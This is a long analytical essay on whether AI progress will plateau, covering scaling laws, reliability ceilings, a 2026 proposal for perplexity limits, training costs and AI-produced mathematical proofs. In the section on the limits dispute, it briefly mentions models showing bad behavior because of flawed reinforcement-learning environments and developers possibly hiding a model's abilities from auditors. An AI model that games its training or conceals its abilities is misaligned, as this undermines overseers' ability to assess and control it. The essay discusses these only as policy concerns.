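One problem with the argument is that the 2020 formula has no E, so it treats all loss as error that a better model could remove. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of text. Developers can hope to halve only the reducible part, which takes about 100 times the computation. That is a large increase, but far less than a million times.

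Coveney and Succi concede that loss is not a true measure of error, because zero loss may not even be desirable and a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. A model may also correct a mistake later in its reasoning. They restrict their analysis to plain language models and say that loss is an even weaker guide to reasoning models. They doubt that agents built from unreliable components can scale sustainably, but offer no measurements of agents. Their arithmetic therefore applies to loss, and the conclusion about reliability needs a further argument.

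### From average loss to useful ability

OpenAI's figures are evidence against a simple link between slow progress in loss and slow progress in ability. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 described earlier is only 23%, though with an exponent of 0.05 it takes about 200 times as much computation. Nobody had to halve the loss to get from GPT-3.5 to models that resolve open mathematical problems.

An average over tokens also hides which tokens improved. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and only one of them is hard to predict, because it names the right function to consider. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.004. The better model can often find the proof, while the original almost never can, but the difference would be too small to see on a chart of loss. A model could also lower its loss much more than this by learning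 how one company's programmers indent their code, without becoming any better at programming.

A model can have a lower loss than another and still get more questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer ten questions by choosing the more probable of two answers. The first gives every correct answer a probability of 51%, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives nine correct answers a probability of 99% and the tenth 40%, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10 because it gives the other nine correct answers much higher probabilities.

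The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that scaling laws describe the decline in perplexity, while users care about the new abilities that appear as models grow, and no comparable law governs those. The experience of 2026 supports them. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. However, the lack of a law for abilities is not evidence that models will plateau.

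Optimists often reply that a small gain can carry a model across a threshold. If a job has 200 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of these jobs. At 99.5% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 82%. For a customer who needs most jobs to succeed, an improvement of less than one percentage point per step would make a useless model useful.

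This explains why abilities can appear suddenly, but it doesn't reduce the resources needed to reach them. The length of the longest job a model finishes half the time is inversely proportional to its error rate, so developers have to halve the error rate to double the length. If Coveney and Succi's exponent of 0.1 applied to that rate, each doubling would take about a thousand times the resources. Time horizons have grown far too quickly for that, which suggests that the mistakes that ruin long jobs are declining faster than loss.

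Checking a model's output is one reason they might. Coveney and Succi suggest letting a model "hallucinate" freely while other components evaluate its proposals. They mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes variants of a program and the system keeps those that score well. Repeated attempts with checking can reduce failures much faster than scaling reduces error. If a model proves a lemma in 10% of independent attempts, and a program recognizes correct proofs, then 50 attempts give a 99.5% chance of success. Another seven attempts more than halve the remaining chance of failure. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources.

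The calculation assumes a perfect checker and attempts that fail for different reasons. If a model misunderstands a problem in the same way every time, more attempts won't help. Most work also has no program that can recognize a good answer. So the best reply to Coveney and Succi is strong for mathematics and parts of programming, but much weaker for a legal opinion or a business plan.

Models may also differ in how much they gain from test-time compute, with some making better use of additional output tokens than others. According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December 2026 that this could explain why two indices of overall capability did not break sharply from their earlier trend when OpenAI's loss did. A model with only moderately good loss could score well by thinking for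 longer, and a later model with much better loss might gain less from the extra thinking. If this is right, a bend in the loss curve need not produce a bend in the ability curve, in either direction.

### A ceiling that depends on the task

Some limits on reliability have nothing to do with size. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for any task as

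R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt, measured in bits. I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Suppose a clerk asks a model to address a letter to one of eight equally likely offices, which is three bits of uncertainty. The prompt names a region that contains two of the offices, which removes two bits. The ceiling is therefore 2/3. (This is a share of information, not of right answers. A model that guesses between the two offices would be right half the time.)

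Majumdar proves that no model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design. The proof relies on a basic result of information theory, that processing a message can't add to the information it contains about something else. A bigger network only processes the prompt in a more elaborate way, so the same limit applies.

But people can often raise the ceiling by changing the prompt. If the clerk adds the postcode, the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar says the ceiling can also be raised for factual questions and medical diagnosis, because a search or another test can supply the missing information. For creative writing, he argues, part of the gap below 1 is permanent, because the right output depends on a reader's taste and has no fixed value. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1 from the start, if any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

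The theorem is seriously limited as an argument for a plateau, because it applies equally to a human expert who sees only the prompt. An employee of ten years may still do better than a model because they remember things that nobody put in the prompt. This gives some support to the sceptics who think continual learning is the missing ability, although better records and search tools could close part of the gap without it.

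A ceiling of 1 doesn't guarantee success either. Majumdar's ceiling measures whether the prompt contains enough information, not how hard the answer is to work out. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in about 1637, was enough to determine whether the theorem was true, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find a proof. Much of the dispute about generality is about this kind of difficulty.

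Majumdar also has a result about long outputs, where errors can accumulate because a model writes one token at a time. If each part of the output depends mainly on nearby parts, the accumulated error stays below a fixed bound. If distant parts depend on one another throughout, as in free-form writing, the error stays above one. Occasional checks by a perfect verifier reduce the error. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence. This is more plausible for a single function than for a large program, where a change to one file can break another.

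He also derives a scaling law, in which loss depends on whichever resource is scarcer:

L = max(A/N^a, B/D^b) + H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt, replaces E. In the earlier example, spending ten times the computation on a bigger model alone removed 25% of the reducible loss. Under Majumdar's formula it would remove none, because the data term would still be 0.15. The usual formula is a special case that holds when developers keep size and data in balance. Majumdar assumes that the correlations between different parts of a text follow a power law, so whether the formula applies to a real mixture of training data depends on whether the correlations in that mixture do too.

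For evidence of ceilings, he looked at tests on which the five best scores were close together. On most writing tests, the top scores had bunched well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where scores had bunched, the best were nearly perfect. Results on factual tests were mixed, with scores on the more ambiguous tests stuck below perfect. Tasks with different ceilings would produce this pattern, but flawed answer keys and disagreement among graders would produce a similar one.

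### The dispute over perplexity limits

In November 2026, Pachocki made the connection between loss and ability a practical question by proposing that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross each limit until they had reached a set standard in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and allowed for looser limits as safety methods improved. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

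Kaplan answered on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarizes in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning. A company can easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. He reported that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents of bad behavior.

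*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives more figures behind the first objection. OpenAI's o1 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o and o3, but its score on Anthropic's capability index, 142.5, falls between theirs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its capability but no maximum.

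Larsen and colleagues, who support the proposal as one measure among several, also worry about cheating, though it isn't always clear what would count as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens differently, and either change could affect the model's perplexity. They think competent auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model to reveal abilities that its developers had hidden.

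How much a limit on loss would slow progress depends on how much models can still improve at the same loss. Ivanov found that open-weight models' scores rose about half as fast when perplexity was held fixed. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it would, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into other methods. His results were much the same whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text, which weakens one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that its losses fell because newer models train on more code.

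Kaplan's evidence supports the sceptics' claim that loss is only a rough measure of what people want from a model. But to argue for a plateau, the sceptics need cases in which loss improved and ability didn't, and in Kaplan's main examples ability rose while loss stayed the same. The sceptics' best case is GPT-4.5, but even there lower loss brought a gain of ten points over GPT-4o, compared with the twenty-two that reinforcement learning brought o3.

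### Text, money and chips

A scaling law describes what more data and computation would achieve but not whether anyone can get them. Text may be the most important constraint. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much of the progress between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each of those years, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

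This seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the gain came from the transformer, but their comparison began in 2012, and developers had already switched to transformers by 2019. Patel and Han warn that their result may understate the value of better model designs, which also made it possible to train at sizes where older designs would have broken down. Selecting text carefully may also matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

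The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, and Patel and Han describe the largest models as able to take in hundreds of trillions. Developers can't repeat that increase because people aren't producing text nearly fast enough. One remedy is synthetic data, which is text that models write for training. Patel and Han did not test whether it works as well as new human text. If it doesn't, they think the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data by testing one selection after another to see which gives the best model.

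Money and electricity limit computation. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. The table shows roughly what such a run, and larger ones, would cost. It assumes chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, rent for $2 an hour, and use 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The last column also assumes that developers have enough data to split the computation well, with both exponents at 0.3.

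| Operations | Chip rental | Electricity | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 0.1 TWh | 100% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 1 TWh | 71% |
| 10^28 | $14 billion | 10 TWh | 50% |
| 10^29 | $140 billion | 100 TWh | 35% |

The training run in the last row would take about 24 million chips running for four months, and as much electricity as a dozen large nuclear reactors produce in a year. At these prices, a company could afford perhaps two more tenfold increases, and the second would cost ten times as much as the first and reduce the loss by less. So the sceptics are right that size alone can't sustain the recent pace for long.

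Developers can also lower a model's loss by improving the training recipe. A recipe that is ten times more efficient lowers loss as much as ten times the computation would, without the extra chips. Anthropic says that better algorithms have contributed more to its recent progress than additional computation. It is unclear how long this can continue, and the scaling law can't predict it, because the formula holds only while the recipe stays the same.

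Loss could also stop falling because companies choose to limit it. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 out of concern about self-improvement. A shared limit on perplexity would flatten the curve. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would probably keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, those unused improvements could bring loss down very quickly, possibly almost to where it would have been without the limit.

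## Do language models solve new problems or recombine old solutions?

The argument for a plateau depends on language models doing badly on problems unlike those in their training data, and prediction loss can't show whether they do. Sceptics could point in 2025 to models that failed children's puzzles, but in 2026 the same kind of system settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics. Whether this refutes the sceptics depends on what each of them meant by a new problem.

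### Three grades of novelty

A problem can be new in at least three ways. It can be a new instance of a known type, require a new combination of known methods, or require a new concept.

Probability theory has examples of all three. A student who can work out the chance of throwing two sixes with two dice can use the same rule on a new instance, three sixes with three dice, and get 1/216. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel boards would land across a crack. He found the answer through a new combination, applying calculus to a question about chance. If the needle is as long as the boards are wide, the answer is 2/π, or about 64%. In 1654, Pascal and Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. They valued each player's position by averaging the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances.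 This new concept, now called expected value, let people state and answer questions about insurance that nobody could have put precisely before.

The line between a new solution and a recombination of old ones is blurry. Averages and fractions already existed in 1654, so a determined sceptic could call expected value a recombination too. A practical test is whether people later use an idea for questions other than the one it was invented for. That usually takes years, so the test is hard to apply to the results in dispute, which are a few months old.

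Sceptics disagree about how much novelty language models can handle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that models are reliable even on new instances. In March 2025, Ruthenis described them as limited to memorized points and their immediate surroundings, which allows for new instances but little else. The programmer Lunt wrote in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, also in 2025, that models are terrible at making "new, useful connections", which rules out most new combinations. Farrell and Gopnik, who compare models to libraries, place the limit at discovery. By October 2025, Ruthenis had raised his own limit to new concepts, at least for mathematics. A result that refutes Lunt may therefore be consistent with Ruthenis's later view.

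### Uneven skill

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell shares Ruthenis's objection that models can succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one. One of her examples is a word problem to which researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the originals.

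Mitchell gives two reasons why a high test score may not show that a system has the ability being tested. A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in training. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. A 2018 network for classifying skin lesions had learned to associate a ruler in the photograph with cancer, because doctors had often placed rulers beside malignant lesions.

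These are good reasons to distrust exam scores. They apply much less to open research problems, where no answer exists for a model to memorize.

Mitchell's examples come from 2025 and earlier, as do the miscounted letters and altered riddles that made Ruthenis think models were sleepwalking. Some of the old weaknesses have nearly gone. Long arithmetic was a standard example of what models couldn't do reliably, but in a test reported by the developer Simon Willison, a model that wrote out its steps got 167 of 169 calculations right. In one trace it wrote "Wait, let me redo this more carefully" and lined up the digits again. Mitchell maintains that strange failures have persisted as the systems have improved. Mathematical results from 2026 support her, although the failures now occur at a much higher level.

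### Apple's puzzle study

Much of the Apple team behind the kiwi problem also ran the best-known experiment on the sceptics' side. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

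The researchers asked each model to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

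The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on two puzzles fit Ruthenis's picture especially well. The model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and the researchers suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare online.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude. He noted that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. He also argued that listing every move in the disk puzzle runs into the models' output limit, and reported that models did well when he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

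The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain the failure on the small puzzle. The output limit explains only some of the other failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000, but the models failed at ten disks even though they were allowed 64,000.

Compounding errors better explain why the collapse is sudden. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves in 36% of its attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about three times in 100,000. A small, constant error rate therefore looks like a sudden loss of reasoning once the puzzle gets long enough. People would do no better if they had to recite a thousand moves without writing anything down, though most would recognize that they needed a pencil.

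Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small, cheap model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled a single move, and they sampled answers for that move until one led the others by a set margin. The prompt contained the strategy, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could discover it, but it did show that a task's length alone doesn't have to make a language model fail.

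By November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had produced 17 million lines of computer-checked proof, in which a single invalid step would have made the proof fail. Unlike Apple's models, Claude had a checker to catch its mistakes, but most people who do long, exact work also have some way of checking it.

### Ninety-six layers and the number 27

Lunt tries to explain why language models must fail, which is more ambitious than listing their failures. He divides thinking into shallow and deep. Shallow thinking includes recall, ordinary conversation and any step-by-step calculation, however long. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. He thinks models have become much better at shallow thinking but hardly better at deep thinking.

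His main reason is the shape of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and information passes through them once, in order, for each token the model writes. Lunt concludes that the model can't solve a problem in one token if the problem needs more than 96 steps. His example comes from the Collatz sequence. If a number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 27, this gives

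27 → 82 → 41 → 124 → 62 → 31 → 94 → 47 → …

The sequence climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. A model that had not memorized the number of steps and had to give it immediately would run out of layers.

The comparison of 111 steps with 96 layers is inexact. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, which is then halved. Treating these two operations as one reduces the count for 27 to 70 steps, which fits within 96 layers. A layer also does a huge number of calculations in parallel, so it need not correspond to one step of the obvious method. A long enough sequence would still exceed 96 steps even with this shortcut, and Lunt is right that a fixed number of layers limits how much sequential work a model can do for each token.

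A chain of thought removes that limit for the answer as a whole. If the model writes out the sequence, it has to do only one halving or tripling at a time. For each new token, the text goes through all 96 layers again, and it now includes the previous number. If the list takes 300 tokens, the model makes 300 passes, or 28,800 layers of computation in sequence.

Theorists have worked out how much a chain of thought adds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) studied idealized transformers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Without a chain of thought, such a model can solve only problems that very shallow, very wide circuits can solve. Most theorists believe that many step-by-step problems lie outside this class, though nobody had proved it when the paper was written. If the chain of thought can grow polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, for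 example), the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showing that *T* written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with *T* logic gates.

Lunt calls chains of thought a hack. He compares the model to a person who thinks for ten seconds, writes one word, and then forgets everything except the words on the page. This exaggerates the forgetting. To write each new token, a transformer can use its internal activity from earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. That activity can include plans, such as the rhymes that Anthropic's researchers found Claude planning in advance. But there is still a bottleneck, because the results of the last layers can return to the first layers only through the token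 the model writes.

The theorems don't refute Lunt's argument either. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will choose a promising line of thought. Lunt's remaining claim is that deep thinking explores a vast number of combinations in parallel, and that working through them one step at a time would take far too long.

But human brains face the same difficulty. A brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even if each one could test a different combination, together they could cover all the possibilities for only about 36 yes-or-no choices, since 2^36 is about 69 billion. So people must have good ideas by learning which combinations are worth trying, not by trying them all at once. A network might learn that too.

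Lunt also suspects that models are so large that they store hundreds of partial copies of the same idea instead of one general version. The evidence for this is mixed. The single swap that changed four of Claude's answers about France suggests that at least some concepts are shared. By the autumn of 2026, there was a more direct way to test whether models could make useful new connections.

### What models proved in 2026

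At the start of the year, the usual standard for a strong model was a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A few months later, Liam Price, who had no university education or formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nature reported that the model's strategy surprised specialists, whereas the strategies in earlier AI solutions had not.

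On May 20, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that *n* points on a plane can form only slightly more than *n* pairs exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model and described it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

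In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns when a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In August, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten more major problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitted that Astra had failed on others, including the Millennium problems (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

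The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. The equations describe the velocity *u* of a fluid at each point:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *p* is pressure, ν is viscosity and *f* is an outside force, such as stirring. The Millennium problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. Under the official statement, either a proof of smoothness without a force or a proof of breakdown with a smooth force would solve the problem. OpenAI's agents proved breakdown with a smooth force, both for unbounded space and for space that repeats periodically. They showed that there is a smooth way to start and stir a fluid after which the equations stop having a smooth solution. The proof doesn't show that this can happen without an outside force.

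Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison quotes OpenAI in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) as saying that the agents found the resolution about 88 hours after the first ones started, and that translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, took another 17 hours.

The basic idea of using a force was not new. In 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used a less smooth force to produce a breakdown in the equations for fluids without viscosity. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had also spent almost a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumors of a solution. Buckmaster thought the approaches were similar and asked whether OpenAI had trained its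 model on the drafts he had entered into its coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied the allegations about the proof's origins. The dispute makes Navier–Stokes a poor example for judging how original a model can be, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

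On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. A typical result took as much computation as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses in three hours, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

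An October paper proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. The paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^24, that limit is about 10^21. The full hypothesis would reduce it to about 10^12.

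Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on the same day. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

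In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

### How new the ideas were

Most of these results are not counterexamples, so machines' skill at finding counterexamples is a poor reason to discount them. A counterexample can sometimes be found by trying a great many cases, whereas a proof has to cover all of them, usually infinitely many. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%. Some counterexamples also need deep ideas, as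 the one about unit distances did.

Another possible explanation is that the models simply searched harder than people can. This is more plausible for 10,000 agents working for days than for the October results. If a proof depends on five choices, each from a hundred known techniques, there are ten billion combinations. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, far too few to write even one token about each combination. The model must have had some way to identify promising combinations.

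There is good direct evidence that language models combine known ideas in new ways. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned by the solutions and calls them "deeply creative". Terence Tao said an AI proof of an Erdős problem revealed a closer connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes than anyone had made explicit before, although he saw hints of it in older work.

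These cases are hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's view from March 2025. He could say that the new solutions lie near memorized ones, but a trick from ergodic theory is not very near two unrelated problems that specialists had failed to solve with it. Lunt's claim is even harder to reconcile with the cases, because Sauer describes the kind of useful new connection that Lunt thought models could make only by accident.

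There is less evidence of new concepts. The October paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers according to what divides them, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of its originality as "nothing much". But a proof can evidently surprise experts even if they consider none of its individual ideas new. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined that such a strong result could be proved without the full Riemann hypothesis.

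The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate for a solution that does more than recombine old ones. The conjecture is about puzzles with many variables, where each rule links two variables and the value of one determines the value of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from one in which hardly any can. If he is right, the standard methods of finding approximate solutions to many optimization problems are about as good as any fast method can be.

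Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a redundant way of writing a value that lets a checker detect cheating by reading a few bits. The "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. For three possible values it needs 2^3 = 8 bits, and for twenty it needs more than a million. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told him the AI proof used neither this code nor the known shorter one. She said it used "a completely new bizarre code" with "some crazy recursive construction".

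Codes with noise-tolerant tests were already the standard tools for such problems, so this code is a new tool of a familiar kind rather than a new field. But it is more than a new application of Sauer's trick. If researchers start using the code to solve other problems, it will deserve to be called a new concept. Moshkovitz thinks there is a lot to learn from it, although she suspects a more natural proof exists.

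She also complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would be able to explain roughly how the proof works. This gap between proving and explaining is the kind of unevenness that Mitchell describes.

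The Riemann proof was also a joint effort. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do alone, even though the theorem is much more famous.

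### Proving theorems and inventing fields

Sceptics can reply that proving a theorem someone else stated is different from inventing a field. This distinction looks more like an excuse if they first made it only after a language model had proved such a theorem.

In March 2025, Ruthenis did not expect models to solve mathematics. By October, seven months before the unit-distance result, he had accepted that they could automate proof, but not that they could invent new fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt also spoke before the main results, suggesting in an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI that models' mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

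The explanation Ruthenis gave in October has held up fairly well. He predicted that a model would recall an obscure result where a person would have to invent something, and Sauer's experience closely fits this prediction. He also thought people invent concepts partly because they can't keep a long argument in mind. A proof that fills 250,000 pages may be long because Claude did not use the concepts a person would have needed to shorten it. Some of the length is probably there because a computer-checked proof has to spell out steps that mathematicians skip.

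His original view of what models would do in mathematics was wrong. The revised October version is consistent with the 2026 results, but it allows for almost any proof, so those results do little to confirm it.

Kucharski published a later version of the argument, *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, a couple of weeks after the unit-distance result. In August, Collas (2026) argued in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs were always "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. Coming late doesn't make this argument wrong, and the Riemann proof illustrates it, since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but still don't know why. But Collas is describing the purpose of mathematics, and a model could be better than every mathematician at inventing concepts and still leave people without understanding.

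Some mathematicians expect the remaining distinction to disappear soon as well. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), written in September, the mathematician Matt Baker predicts that AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative people in the field. This is a forecast, though Baker thinks the evidence clearly points that way.

The results of 2026 can't settle whether a model can think of a question that nobody has asked, because people had already stated nearly all the problems. OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000, and djbinder's ranking consists of questions that mathematicians had been writing about for years. It also isn't obvious how many people can think of such a question. Most professional mathematicians never found a field, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If sceptics require a language model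 to found one, they are asking for an ability closer to Pascal's and Fermat's than to most people's.

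## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

Mathematicians had already stated the problems that models solved in 2026, and a program could check the proofs. Most jobs have neither a problem stated in advance nor a program that can check the result. If training on checkable tasks also makes models better at planning, writing and choosing what to work on, the sceptics' case is much weaker. If it doesn't, models could keep proving theorems but stop becoming more general.

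### Why a checker allows so much practice

Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming tasks, each with its own tests, and a model makes 64 attempts at each task. If an attempt takes two seconds to test, a thousand computers can grade all 640,000 attempts in about 21 minutes. A person who spent ten minutes grading each attempt would need about 53 years of full-time work. The developer can adjust the model's parameters, grade another 640,000 attempts the same day, and repeat this until the computing budget runs out.

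A common training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the attempt's reward, say 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. If 4 of 16 attempts are valid, each valid proof has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The method then makes the text of the valid proofs more likely and that of the failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all 16 attempts fail, the method has nothing to compare, which is the difficulty Ruthenis raised. However, developers can automatically find problems the model sometimes solves by trying it on many.

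None of this works for business strategy. A company that asks a model whether to open a branch in Lyon won't know for years whether the advice was good. It can open the branch only once, it never finds out what would have happened otherwise, and a recession may affect the branch's results more than the decision did. An essay can be judged sooner, but somebody has to read it, and readers disagree. A research direction has both problems, since experts disagree about it at the start and may wait years to find out who was right.

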